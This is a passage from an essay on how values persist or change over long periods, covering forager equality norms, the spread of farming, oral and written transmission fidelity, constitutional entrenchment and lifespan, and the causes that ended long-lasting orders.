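A tool can stay the same while its users' values change. People have sewn with eyed needles for about 40,000 years, in foraging bands, monarchies and democracies. If only the needles had survived, archaeologists might conclude that little else had changed. Likewise, we can't tell from a handaxe whether its maker had a chief, how the band divided its meat or whether anyone thought the division was fair.

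A practice can also persist because nobody has thought of an alternative. A toolmaker in East Africa a million years ago may have made handaxes because he had never imagined a spear with a stone tip. The !Kung, by contrast, knew that a man could try to become a chief, and they worked every day to prevent it. Both situations could look equally stable in the archaeological record, but stability that depends on ignorance can end as soon as someone thinks of something better.

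A norm that persists because people enforce it is stronger evidence of lock-in than slow change alone, but archaeologists can hardly ever observe such a norm in the Paleolithic. Their million-year record covers tools and includes almost nothing about norms, so slow change in tools doesn't show that norms also changed slowly.

### How farming won

Boehm's sanctions worked against ambitious people within the band. They were not much use against a larger group that wanted the band's land.

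Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, treats the spread of farming as a result of competition that happened without anyone choosing it. Farmers could get more food from the same area than foragers, so they had larger populations. As their numbers grew, they came into conflict with foragers over land and tended to win. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years almost everybody was a farmer.

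Most people would probably not have chosen this outcome, because early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than foragers. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake, because humanity never decided to do it. Stone Age people had no way to agree worldwide to remain foragers. A band that refused to farm could have kept its way of life only until its neighbours' population grew and needed more land.

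Assadi calls this interpretation plausible but not established. Ancient DNA supports it in much of Europe, where farmers whose ancestors came from what is now Turkey largely replaced or absorbed the earlier foragers. Elsewhere, foragers domesticated plants themselves or adopted crops from their neighbours. Many families must have planted their first fields for sensible reasons, without intending anything like the eventual result.

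Competition of this kind can change a region's values without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 10 communities accept chiefs and 90 do not. The 10 double in number every 200 years by splitting and settling new land, while the number of the others stays at 90. After 1,000 years, there are 320 communities with chiefs, or 78 percent of the total, though none of the original 90 has abandoned its beliefs. If the growing communities then take the others' land, their share rises further.

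Boehm dates the spread of chiefdoms to about 5,000 years ago, several thousand years after the first farms. Woodburn's theory suggests why farming eventually made them easier to establish. A ruler can seize a stored harvest, and a family that has spent months working a field can't easily leave to escape him.

### Where equality norms survived

Foragers kept norms of equality into the twentieth century mostly in places that farmers had not wanted or had not yet taken, such as parts of the Kalahari and the Arctic. Similar norms survived among some people who had stopped foraging, which supports Boehm in his disagreement with Woodburn.

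The Navajo of the American Southwest had become herders but still lived in small, independent groups and disapproved of pushy behaviour. In 1961, Boehm visited a Navajo medicine man who had promised to tell him something important. About ten minutes into their polite conversation, Boehm jumped up, fetched a watermelon from his truck and presented it with a short speech. This was far too aggressive by Navajo standards. The visit ended without the medicine man telling him what he had promised, and he was always away when Boehm came back.

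The !Kung were under more direct pressure. In the mid-1970s, the people of Dobe, in Botswana, had to register a new well in a leader's name. Officials favoured !Xoma, who spoke the national language fluently and argued the community's case well. The people of Dobe chose a man who hardly spoke at the meetings but whose family had long owned the place. Lee took this as a sign that they did not yet understand how insecure their land was. He expected that dealing with councils and land boards would make assertive leaders unavoidable.

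## Writing, canon and print: copying values more accurately

The !Kung could learn how their great-grandparents had chosen leaders only from the memories of older people, who had also relied on what their elders told them. Writing, closed canons and printing let people check what they had learned against an older record. If values change mainly because people copy them badly, these tools should make values last much longer.

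### How errors accumulate

Transmission fidelity is the accuracy with which one generation passes a value, text or practice to the next. If each generation passes on a rule unchanged with the same probability f, the rule survives n generations with probability f to the power n.

| Chance of passing unchanged (f) | Chance of lasting 120 generations (3,000 years) | Chance of lasting 40,000 generations (1 million years) |
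|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 in a million | Effectively zero |
| 0.99 | 30% | Effectively zero |
| 0.999 | 89% | 4 in 10^18 |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 67% |

A small improvement in accuracy therefore makes a large difference over 3,000 years.

This model assumes that each generation can learn only from the one before, so mistakes are never corrected. With a fixed original, later generations can learn from the source directly. Suppose scribes copy a book of 100,000 words and get one word in 10,000 wrong, or ten words per copy. After 3,000 years, the latest copy will contain about 1,200 mistakes if each generation copies the previous generation's copy, but only about ten if every scribe works from the original.

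But originals wear out. If the scribes have to replace their original every 300 years, the text will have picked up about 100 mistakes after 3,000 years. A durable material helps, which is one reason Egyptian scribes could revive styles from inscriptions many centuries old.

Scribes can also compare copies. Suppose three of them copy the same book separately, and readers accept any word that at least two copies share. The chance that two scribes miscopy the same word, anywhere in the book, is about 0.3 percent. It would be higher if the scribes had the same habits, such as replacing rare words with familiar ones.

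### Learning from several people

Customs that nobody writes down can benefit from a similar kind of redundancy. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, modelled a population in which each person tries to learn a custom from n people of the previous generation. If a share x of that generation has the custom, and each attempt to learn it from someone who has it succeeds with probability p, the share in the next generation is

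1 − (1 − px)^n

If each person had one teacher and p were 0.9, fewer than half of people would have the custom after seven generations, and it would eventually disappear. If each person had two teachers, the share would settle at about 99 percent. In a large population, a custom can last if p times n is greater than 1, so even poor learners can keep it going if they have enough teachers.

The model counts a custom as either present or absent, so it can't show whether people still practise it in the same way. *The advantage of multiple cultural parents in the cultural transmission of stories* (2012) tested a related idea with chains of people who passed on a story, and found an advantage when people had more than one source.

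Greater fidelity doesn't necessarily make a culture more static. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group that begins with two simple traits. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents a basic trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one. They treated a lower rate of loss as higher fidelity, because traits last longer when people copy them accurately.

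The loss rate explained 75 percent of the variance in the simulation's overall measure of how rich and complex the cultures became. Complex cultures developed only when losses made up no more than about half of all events. This threshold is partly arithmetic, since a group that loses traits more often than it gains them can't accumulate many. But the simulation also shows how accurate copying can promote change, because a group that forgets little has more traits to modify and combine, and the new versions can exist alongside the old ones. By the same logic, a society that preserves its old values very accurately may also preserve values that compete with them.

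### When forgetting is useful

Without written records, people may not notice that their traditions have changed. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt argued that members of oral societies remember what still matters to them and forget or reinterpret the rest. They called this process "homeostatic", by analogy with how a body keeps its condition steady.

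Their best-known example comes from the Tiv of Nigeria, who could recite about twelve generations of ancestors and used these genealogies in court to settle people's rights and duties. Early British administrators wrote the genealogies down. Forty years later, their successors were still using the lists, but the Tiv said the lists were wrong. Families had grown, divided and moved in the meantime, and the Tiv had adjusted their genealogies to match, apparently without realizing it.

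The Gonja of northern Ghana are an even clearer case. Around 1900, they said that the founder of their state had seven sons, who became the first chiefs of its seven divisions. The divisional chiefs took turns ruling the whole state. Two of the divisions then disappeared, and sixty years later the Gonja said that the founder had five sons.

An inaccurate tradition can help preserve an institution. The Gonja kept their rule about taking turns, and forgetting two of the sons probably made that easier. If all seven names had been written down, the Gonja would have had to explain why two branches of the family no longer had a claim.

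Later readers have credited Goody with the view that literacy transforms societies by itself, an interpretation Cole and Cole call "the Goody myth". Goody and Watt accepted that some oral traditions resist change, especially when people recite them in ritual or train specialists to remember them.

### Vedic recitation

The best example of such a tradition is the recitation of the Vedas, the oldest sacred texts of Hinduism. *The Fidelity of Oral Tradition and the Origins of Science* (Staal 1986) dates the composition of the oldest, the Rigveda, to within a few centuries of 1500 BCE. Priests had arranged its 1,028 hymns into a fixed collection by about 1200 BCE. They had no writing, so they taught boys to recite the hymns from memory.

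To protect the wording, teachers separated the hymns into individual words and had pupils recite the words in overlapping patterns. In the table, each number stands for a word.

| Pattern | Order of the words | Times a reciter says each word, except near the ends |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous recitation | 1 2 3 4 | 1 |
| *Krama* | 12 / 23 / 34 | 2 |
| *Jata* | 122112 / 233223 / 344334 | 6 |
| *Ghana* | 1221123321123 / 2332234432234 | 13 |

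In continuous recitation, a reciter might skip from word 2 to word 4 without noticing. In the krama pattern, if he forgets the pair 23, he goes from 12 to 34, and the break is obvious. To lose word 3 without a trace, he would have to drop it from both pairs, invent the pair 24, and make matching changes in all the other patterns. Sanskrit also changes the sounds where two words meet, rather as English speakers say "an apple" instead of "a apple", so a word with the wrong neighbour may sound wrong.

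Oral recitation seems to have preserved the Rigveda with extraordinary accuracy. Staal reports that quotations of it in other works always have the same wording. The hymns also fit modern linguists' findings about early Indo-European languages, which the reciters could not have known. *The Development of the Vedic Canon and its Schools* (Witzel 1997) compares the Vedas to tape recordings.

Witzel says the comparison holds strictly only after priests had collected and edited the hymns, though he thinks earlier changes were minimal. *Frits Staal on the sameness of Vedic recitation*, a 2024 discussion among scholars, notes that the wording varied when people reused verses from the Rigveda in other Vedas. The earliest surviving Vedic manuscripts that Witzel mentions date from about 1040 CE, so nobody can check the first two thousand years of recitation against a written copy.

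Writing was not always more accurate than memory, either. According to Staal, the oral versions differ from one another less than the later manuscripts do. Witzel adds that Vedic texts with only a few reciters have more deviations, because there was little check on the medieval written copies. This roughly fits Enquist and colleagues' model, in which having several teachers protects a tradition.

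The priests took such care because they believed a ritual would fail unless they pronounced every syllable and accent correctly. In one story, a speaker calls for a being who will destroy the god Indra, but puts the accent in the wrong place and gets one whom Indra destroys. Indians could have relied on writing from at least the third century BCE, as Rocher (1994) notes in *Orality and Textuality in the Indian Context*. But the *Mahabharata*, a Sanskrit epic, condemns to hell people who write down the Vedas.

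Strict social rules supported the method. Gerety's *Digital Guru* describes how Nambudiri Brahmins in Kerala still teach sacred songs face to face, using voice and hand gestures, with hereditary limits on who may teach and learn. Vedic recitation shows that people can preserve a long text accurately without writing. Few traditions could justify this much effort, though, so it isn't evidence that people usually do.

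Accurate recitation of the Rigveda is weak evidence that priests preserved its values. Rocher recalls a boy of five or six who recited the *Bhagavad Gita*, a later Sanskrit text, perfectly without understanding Sanskrit. His father planned to explain the meaning later. Many Vedic priests never learn the meaning of what they recite, and Staal points out that no method comparable to recitation fixed the meaning of the Vedic verses. One ancient ritualist argued that the verses had no meaning. The Rigveda addresses more hymns to Indra than to any other god, and priests still recite them, but he now has very few temples.

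### Closed texts and open interpretations

A canon is a closed set of texts or forms that people treat as authoritative and may not alter. The Egyptologist Jan Assmann argues in *Cultural Memory and Early Civilization*, first published in German in 1992, that once a text is closed, scribes can no longer update it when circumstances change. They can only reinterpret it through commentary, so a class of specialists develops to do this. The Confucian canon worked this way, since students learned both the classics and the official commentary on them.

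The biblical law on debt shows how far conduct can change while a text stays fixed. Deuteronomy forbids people to add to its commands or remove any. It requires lenders to cancel debts every seventh year and forbids them to turn away a poor borrower because that year is near. According to the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, people were refusing to lend anyway.

The sage Hillel, who lived around the end of the first century BCE, responded with a document called a *prosbul*. In it, a lender declared before judges that he could collect his debts whenever he wished. The usual explanation is that the lender transferred the debts to the court, and the command to cancel debts applied only to individuals. Lenders could now collect after the seventh year without any change to the text of Deuteronomy.

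Whether the value persisted depends on how one describes it. Hillel weakened the rule that gave borrowers a fresh start, but to keep credit available to the poor, which the same chapter also requires. The canon still constrained him, because he could not repeal the command and had to find a legal way around it.

A closed text can also make an established interpretation less secure. As long as the old wording survives, a critic can claim that the official interpreters have misunderstood it. In the sixteenth century, Martin Luther used the Bible this way to attack practices the Catholic Church had built up over centuries.

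### Printing and the Reformation

Printing greatly reduced the risk that a text would be lost. Suppose each copy of a book has a 1 percent chance of surviving 500 years. The chance that at least one copy survives is about 3 percent with three copies and more than 99.99 percent with 1,000, unless the same fire or censor threatens them all. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1791 that the way to save historical records was "such a multiplication of copies, as shall place them beyond the reach of accident".

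The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made this kind of preservation central to *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), which argues that printing gave texts a new fixity. Scribes introduced different errors into each manuscript. With print, readers in distant cities could study nearly identical copies, compare notes and send corrections for the next edition, so knowledge could accumulate instead of decaying as scribes copied it.

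Adrian Johns disagreed in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that printing did not by itself keep texts fixed, and that readers could trust a book only once printers, booksellers and authorities had worked to make it trustworthy. Early printers often pirated one another's books. They also often corrected pages partway through a print run, so copies of the same edition had different texts. In 1631, the king's printers in London produced a Bible that omitted the word "not" from "Thou shalt not commit adultery".

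That Bible is some evidence for both views. The press reproduced one person's mistake in perhaps a thousand copies, but readers could easily spot it because so many correct Bibles were in circulation. Johns is probably right that machines alone did not make texts reliable. But once people had established reliable editions, printers could preserve them far more cheaply than scribes could.

The low cost of printing matters as much for value lock-in as its accuracy. The Catholic Church used the new presses to print Bibles and indulgences (documents that promised relief from punishment for sins), but its critics could use the presses too. Eisenstein cites an estimate that Luther's works sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520.

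In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin compared the spread of Protestantism in European cities that had a printing press by 1500 and cities that did not. Cities with a press might have differed in other ways, such as wealth or literacy, so he used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg developed his press, as an instrument. Printers spread out from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get presses earlier. Rubin estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

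Distance from Mainz may reflect other regional differences that affected religion, a version of the problem Kelly found in many persistence studies. The estimate is therefore less certain than it looks, but it fits the historical evidence that reformers relied heavily on printed pamphlets.

Printing did not favour dissent everywhere. China's rulers had the Confucian classics printed between 932 and 953, five centuries before Gutenberg, and cheap copies later helped students prepare for the civil service examinations. Printing's effect seems to have depended on who could use it and whether readers had a rival doctrine to choose. Europe's many competing governments made it hard for any one authority to suppress a book.

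### Questions the author never answered

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that anyone who questions a piece of writing gets the same words back every time. More accurate copying does not solve this problem, because even a perfect copy of a rule may not settle a case its author never imagined.

Exodus, for example, forbids lighting a fire on the Sabbath. When electric lights came into use, rabbis knew the wording of the command but had to decide whether it covered switching on a bulb. Most Orthodox authorities agreed that people should not do it, but for different reasons. Some considered a glowing filament a kind of fire, while others thought that completing a circuit was a forbidden kind of building. The choice of reason mattered more with LEDs, which have no glowing filament.

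Suppose the wording of a rule has a 99.9 percent chance of passing unchanged to each generation, and its interpretation has a 99 percent chance. The chance that both last 3,000 years is about 27 percent. Perfect copying of the words would raise this only to 30 percent, because nearly all the risk comes from interpretation.

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, writing preserves less information than digitally storing entire minds would, and people could consult those minds about new choices. Until now, anyone with a question about an old text has had to ask living people, whose judgement may differ from the author's.

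## National constitutions: trying to bind the future by law

The drafters of a constitution usually want their rules to outlast them, and many add rules about who may change the text and how. Entrenchment makes a rule legally harder to change than ordinary law, or forbids changing it at all. Constitutions have been counted more thoroughly than any other deliberate attempt to make rules last, because governments normally announce when they adopt or discard one.

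Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he proposed that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because he estimated that most of the adults alive when it began would be dead by then. Constitutions have typically lasted about that long.

### How long constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) recorded all 792 constitutions they could find in independent states between 1789 and 2006. They left out the United Kingdom, which has no single written constitution.

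In their data, a constitution ends when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. By this definition, the US Constitution was a replacement for the Articles of Confederation, not an amendment, because its framers ignored the Articles' amendment procedure. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 of the 792 constitutions and suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force.

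Elkins and colleagues estimated that constitutions last 17 years on average, using survival analysis to account for those still in force. Half of constitutions had ended by age 18, and only 19 percent reached 50. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe but about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. It fell from 21 years in the period up to the First World War to 12 years since.

The team's book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), revised the life expectancy to 19 years. According to the publisher's description, only half of constitutions last more than nine years, but this is probably a mistake, since the book's conclusion gives 19 and notes that this matches Jefferson's proposal.

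Constitutions may become less likely to end as they age, though states don't seem to. In the 2007 estimates, the risk of a constitution ending was highest around ages 10 and 35 and began to fall only as constitutions approached 50. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a blog post about the book, instead gives a single peak at age 15, when about 27 in every 1,000 constitutions end each year, falling to about 20 by age 50. These rates look too low, since half of all constitutions would last at least 25 years even if the peak rate applied at every age. The decline may also just reflect the early loss of fragile constitutions.

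Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, found that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions had reached the age of 100. Sweden's lasted 165 years before the country replaced it in 1974.

### What makes a constitution more likely to end

To compare possible causes, Elkins and colleagues used a Weibull model, in which the risk of death at age t is

λpt^(p−1) × r₁ × r₂ × …

The first part is a baseline risk, which falls with age if p is less than 1. Each r is a hazard ratio, the factor by which some circumstance multiplies that risk. A ratio of 2 doubles the risk and a ratio of 0.5 halves it. These are some of their estimates:

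| Circumstance | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| A coup | 2.21 |
| Each point of movement towards autocracy on a standard scale | 1.09 |
| Each point of movement towards democracy | 1.02 (not statistically significant) |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the past five years | 1.12 |
| A court with the power to review laws | 0.57 |
| The longest text, compared with the shortest | 0.26 |
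| The easiest amendment procedure, compared with the hardest | 0.05 |

Wars and coups make a constitution more likely to be replaced, but more than half of constitutions survive them. A country's regime and its constitution can also change independently. After Chile returned to democracy, it kept the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had introduced in 1980 but amended it heavily, and voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions, more than any other country in the data, but its government was authoritarian for most of its history.

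Ease of amendment affected a constitution's survival more than any other feature drafters can choose. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 percent for one that was a standard deviation harder to amend. In a model of this kind, that gap means the rigid constitution's risk of ending in any given year is nearly six times as high.

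Even flexible constitutions are short-lived compared with the orders of Egypt or China. A constitution with a 70 percent chance of surviving each 50-year period would have about a one in two billion chance of lasting 3,000 years.

Elkins and colleagues also expected constitutions to last longer if more people took part in making them, since those who helped to make a constitution might be more willing to defend it. The evidence is mixed. Ratification by the public or an elected convention was associated with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies but not in autocracies, where a referendum may mean little. Constitutions written under foreign occupation did not end significantly sooner than others. Japan's, which American officials drafted during the occupation, has been in force since 1947.

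Longer, more detailed constitutions lasted slightly better than shorter ones, which surprised the researchers. They had predicted the opposite because specific commitments are more likely to get in a leader's way. Ginsburg and Melton later suggested that a detailed text is a sign that the parties trusted each other enough to agree on details, and that it can include benefits for powerful groups, who then have a reason to defend it. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result.

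None of these estimates comes from an experiment. Countries that make their constitutions easy to amend may differ in other ways that help those constitutions last, such as having politicians who are used to compromise.

### Why leaders amend or replace

Elkins and colleagues explain the importance of flexibility with a story about an ambitious president who wants to do something the constitution forbids, such as serve a third term. A war or economic crisis may strengthen the temptation but isn't necessary. The president can obey, change the limit by amendment or friendly interpretation, or get rid of the constitution. Other politicians and the public then decide whether to resist.

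Suppose a third term is worth 10 to the president, and the drawbacks of each way of getting it, such as bargaining with opponents and risking an uprising, are scored on the same scale. The president will choose the way with the lowest score, provided it is below 10.

| Cost of amending | Cost of replacing | The president's choice | Does the term limit survive? | Does the constitution survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
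| 4 | 7 | Amend | No | Yes |
| 15 | 7 | Replace | No | No |
| 4 | 12 | Amend | No | Yes |
| 15 | 12 | Retire | Yes | Yes |

Making amendment harder protects the term limit only if replacing the constitution is also too difficult. Otherwise the country loses both. Easy amendment lets the country remove the limit and keep the constitution, even in the third row, where a rigid procedure would have preserved both. Statistics on how long constitutions last therefore don't measure how long their rules last.

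Latin America has examples of all three choices. Getúlio Vargas faced a ban on re-election in Brazil's 1934 constitution, so in 1937 he declared the constitution void and issued a new one. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela lacked the legislative support to amend their constitutions, and oversaw their replacement in 1993 and 1999. In Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, later presidents won amendments that let them run again, and the constitutions survived.

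Elkins and colleagues cite Mexico as an example of a presidential term limit that held, but it held slightly less consistently than they suggest. Congress amended the 1917 constitution so that Álvaro Obregón could return to the presidency. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office. Mexico restored the full ban in 1933.

How hard it is to replace a constitution depends mainly on whether people will defend it. A judge can't stop an army, and a citizen who protests alone will probably go to prison. But if a constitution clearly limits presidents to one term, everyone can recognize a violation and expect others to recognize it too, which makes joint resistance easier. A constitution that works this way is a self-enforcing norm, like caste endogamy. So far only people have been able to enforce a constitution, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could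 eventually do so.

### How Norway kept its constitution

States adopted 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814, and only those of the United States and Norway are still in force. An assembly at Eidsvoll wrote Norway's constitution in May 1814, after the great powers had promised Norway to Sweden and while Swedish troops were returning from fighting Napoleon. By November, Norway had accepted a union with Sweden and amended the constitution to allow for it.

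Norway's parliament can amend the constitution with a two-thirds vote. Members must propose the amendment before a general election, and the parliament elected afterwards decides on it. This is slow, but it requires fewer separate approvals than most countries' procedures. By 2014, Norway had made 316 amendments in 67 separate years.

The amendments changed who belonged to the political community. The original text barred Jews and Jesuits from the country. Amendments admitted Jews in 1851 and Jesuits in 1956. Most men gained the vote in 1898, and women gained it on equal terms in 1913. Until 2012, at least half the cabinet had to belong to the state church. Norway also changed from a monarchy in which the king chose the government to a parliamentary democracy.

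Norway's constitution is therefore good evidence that a flexible document can last, but not that its drafters' values can. It is still in force, but without some of the exclusions that members of the Eidsvoll assembly voted for.

Ginsburg and Melton consider Norway's constitution a better model than the older US constitution. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* reports that they describe the American document as an outlier that lacks inclusion, detail and flexibility. One possible explanation is that the Supreme Court has updated much of it through interpretation. Norway's foreign ministry funded the paper, which came out for the Norwegian constitution's bicentenary, but the funding doesn't affect the amendment counts.

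### Rules that nobody may amend

Some drafters go further and forbid certain amendments altogether. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found such clauses in 212 of 742 national constitutions, or 29 percent. They appear in 17 percent of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 and 54 percent of those adopted between 1989 and 2013. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, describes how drafters use them to protect fragile political bargains. The protected subjects include human rights, secularism, an official religion and national territory. She also lists eleven constitutions with unamendable limits on leaders' terms.

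The best-known unamendable clause is Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution. It forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into federal states. The drafters had seen how little protection an ordinary amendment procedure offered. In 1933, after the arrest of many Communist deputies, parliament passed a constitutional amendment that let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own.

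Germany's Constitutional Court decides what Article 79(3) protects. In 1970, a divided court upheld an amendment that let officials tap telephones without telling the people involved or giving them access to a court. In 2009, it allowed Germany to ratify the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, but ruled that the country could not join a European federal state unless its people adopted a new constitution. So even this clause does not rule out replacing the constitution. The clause has lasted 77 years, but in a prosperous democracy where few politicians have wanted to abolish what it protects.

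The US Constitution forbids depriving any state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The rule has not changed since 1789, but its effect has grown as state populations have diverged. In 1790 the most populous state, Virginia, had about 13 times as many people as the least populous, Delaware. In 2020 California had nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, though each still had two senators.

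Equal representation in the Senate might have survived without its special protection. Any amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 can block it, and more than 13 small states benefit from equal representation. Some lawyers also think Americans could get around the protection by first repealing the clause that contains it.

In Honduras, an unamendable rule failed while the constitution stayed in force. The 1982 constitution barred former presidents from holding the office again, and even proposing to change this rule was punishable by removal from office. In 2009, President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a poll on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents accused him of wanting to stay in power, and soldiers flew him out of the country.

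In 2012, the Honduran Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Three years later, the chamber set aside the 33-year-old ban on re-election, ruling that it violated basic rights, including free speech. Hernández, who was president by then, won a disputed second term in 2017.

Leaders elsewhere have escaped unamendable term limits by replacing the whole constitution, as the model of the ambitious president predicts. Denis Sassou Nguesso did this in the Republic of Congo in 2015, and Alpha Condé in Guinea in 2020. Both then won another term, though Guinea's army overthrew Condé in 2021. By contrast, Guatemala's unamendable ban on presidential re-election has remained in force since 1986.

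Such clauses do not bind other countries. Ukraine's constitution forbids amendments that would violate the country's territorial integrity, but Russia still seized Crimea in 2014.

No study seems to have shown that unamendable clauses prolong either the constitutions that contain them or the rules they protect. This would be hard to show. Drafters may protect a rule because they expect someone to attack it, which would make the clauses look ineffective, or because nearly everyone supports it, which would make the clauses look effective. A good test would compare protected and unprotected rules that faced similar threats.

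Bolivia's constitution of 1828 is an extreme case. It forbade any amendment until 1838, but Bolivians replaced it in 1831.

### Do amendment rules matter?

Scholars also disagree about how much ordinary amendment rules affect how often constitutions are amended. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, argue that the rules matter less than a country's amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, whatever the proposal. In their analysis of about 790 constitutions, the formal rules never had a statistically significant effect.

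They could not observe these attitudes directly, so they used the rate of amendment under the country's previous constitution. This works poorly for some countries. As *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out, the United States' previous constitution was the Articles of Confederation, which nobody amended. The measure therefore implies that American amendment culture has not changed since the 1780s.

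The previous amendment rate could also reflect formal rules. If the drafters of a new constitution copied the old amendment procedure, that might explain why the two constitutions had similar rates. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2020) covers up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries and uses separate measures of national culture. More individualistic countries, and those more comfortable with uncertainty, amended their constitutions more often. Once Tarabar and Young controlled for these traits, the previous amendment rate no longer reliably predicted the new one. Their results suggest that culture matters but that Ginsburg and Melton measured it poorly.

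The political scientist George Tsebelis defended the importance of formal rules in 2022 and again in 2025, arguing that earlier researchers had looked for the wrong pattern. Strict procedures make amendments rare, but politicians who are content with the constitution will leave it alone even when it is easy to amend. Amendment rates should therefore be low wherever the rules are strict, and vary widely wherever they are easy. A standard regression tests only for a difference in average rates, so it can miss much of this pattern.

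Tsebelis tested the idea on 103 democracies. He measured how strict each country's amendment rules were by combining the number of bodies that must approve an amendment with the majority each one needs, and asked experts to rate how important the amendments were. Countries with stricter rules passed fewer amendments and differed less from one another in how many they passed. The pattern was clearest for important amendments. Most of the cultural measures he added had no clear effect. The expert ratings are a weak point, since some countries had only one rater and none had more than six.

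Tsebelis's theory is probably the better one for democracies, because it explains why easy amendment rules don't always lead to many amendments. Ginsburg and Melton's sample also included dictatorships, where a ruler may be able to pass any amendment whatever the procedure.

The dispute also affects the claim that flexibility prolongs a constitution's life. In 2007, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated flexibility from the formal amendment procedures. If those procedures barely affect how often countries amend their constitutions, as Ginsburg and Melton later argued, it is hard to see how they could help constitutions last by making amendment easier. Tsebelis's result would make this explanation plausible again, at least for democracies.

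### What a new constitution keeps

Some of a constitution's rules can survive its replacement. Elkins and colleagues compared the texts of constitutions on 92 features. Texts from before and after a year with amendments had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. New constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced. Replacement therefore usually changes much more than amendment does, but new constitutions still resemble old ones.

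Some of that resemblance may not come from inheritance. Nearly all constitutions set up a legislature and courts, so constitutions from unrelated countries would also be similar. To estimate how much a country keeps from its previous constitution, researchers would need to compare the 0.53 correlation with the usual correlation between unrelated constitutions.

The line between amendment and replacement isn't always clear, either. South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution several times, but it did so through formal amendments, so the constitution counts as having survived. Afghanistan made only minor changes in 1990 but called the result a new constitution.

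In France, a ban on abolishing the republic has outlasted the earlier constitutions that contained it. Parliament adopted the ban in 1884 as an amendment that forbade any proposal to change the republican form of government. In July 1940, after France's defeat by Germany, parliament gave Marshal Pétain the power to write a new constitution, and he replaced the republic with an authoritarian state despite the ban. But the 1946 constitution restored the ban, and the present constitution, adopted in 1958, kept it.

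## Why long-lasting orders ended

Constitutions usually end on a known date, but most older orders took decades or centuries to end, and some haven't ended yet.

| Order | Main stabilizing mechanism | What changed while it lasted | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharaonic Egypt | Kings, temples and trained priests who depended on one another | Dynasties, the rulers' origins, the language of government | Loss of temple income and patrons, then Christianity |
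| Imperial China | Examinations that gave families a stake in the canon | Dynasties, the official reading of the classics, family morals | Defeats by industrial powers, abolition of the examinations, revolution |
| Caste endogamy | Families that shun anyone who marries out | Governments, religions, occupations, caste ranks | Still in force; schooling and city life have weakened it only slightly |
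| Equality among mobile foragers | Ridicule, disobedience and the freedom to leave | Mostly unknown before recent centuries | Farmers took the land, and stored food made rulers harder to escape |
| The Rigveda | Patterned recitation, taught by many priests | The meaning of the hymns and the gods people worship | Still recited, but with little authority over conduct |
| National constitutions | Amendment rules, and people willing to defend them | Amended clauses and court interpretations | Coups, wars and leaders who wanted more power |

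Four causes explain most of the table's last column: outside competition, succession, internal conflict and cultural drift. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a similar list for governments, with new technology in place of drift, and warns that its categories overlap and omit some causes. In the table, new technology mostly helped end orders by giving a competitor an advantage, as farming did.

### Outside competition

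Conquest is the most obvious way for an order to end, but it is much more likely to destroy a state than the state's values. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. But Egypt's priests and China's scholars kept their positions under foreign rulers because those rulers needed them.

The rivals that did end these orders had less use for the institutions and people already in place. Christianity had its own clergy and scriptures, the industrial powers had their own schools and officials, and farmers wanted the foragers' land rather than their cooperation. How much competition threatens an order therefore depends on what its rivals need from it as well as how strong they are.

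A rival can also weaken an order without invading, when its example undermines the confidence of people inside the system. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. China's reformers similarly looked to Japan before the court abolished the examinations.

### Succession and generational replacement

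Every order that relies on people has to replace them. A new ruler may have different values from the last one, and each new generation has to learn the order's values.

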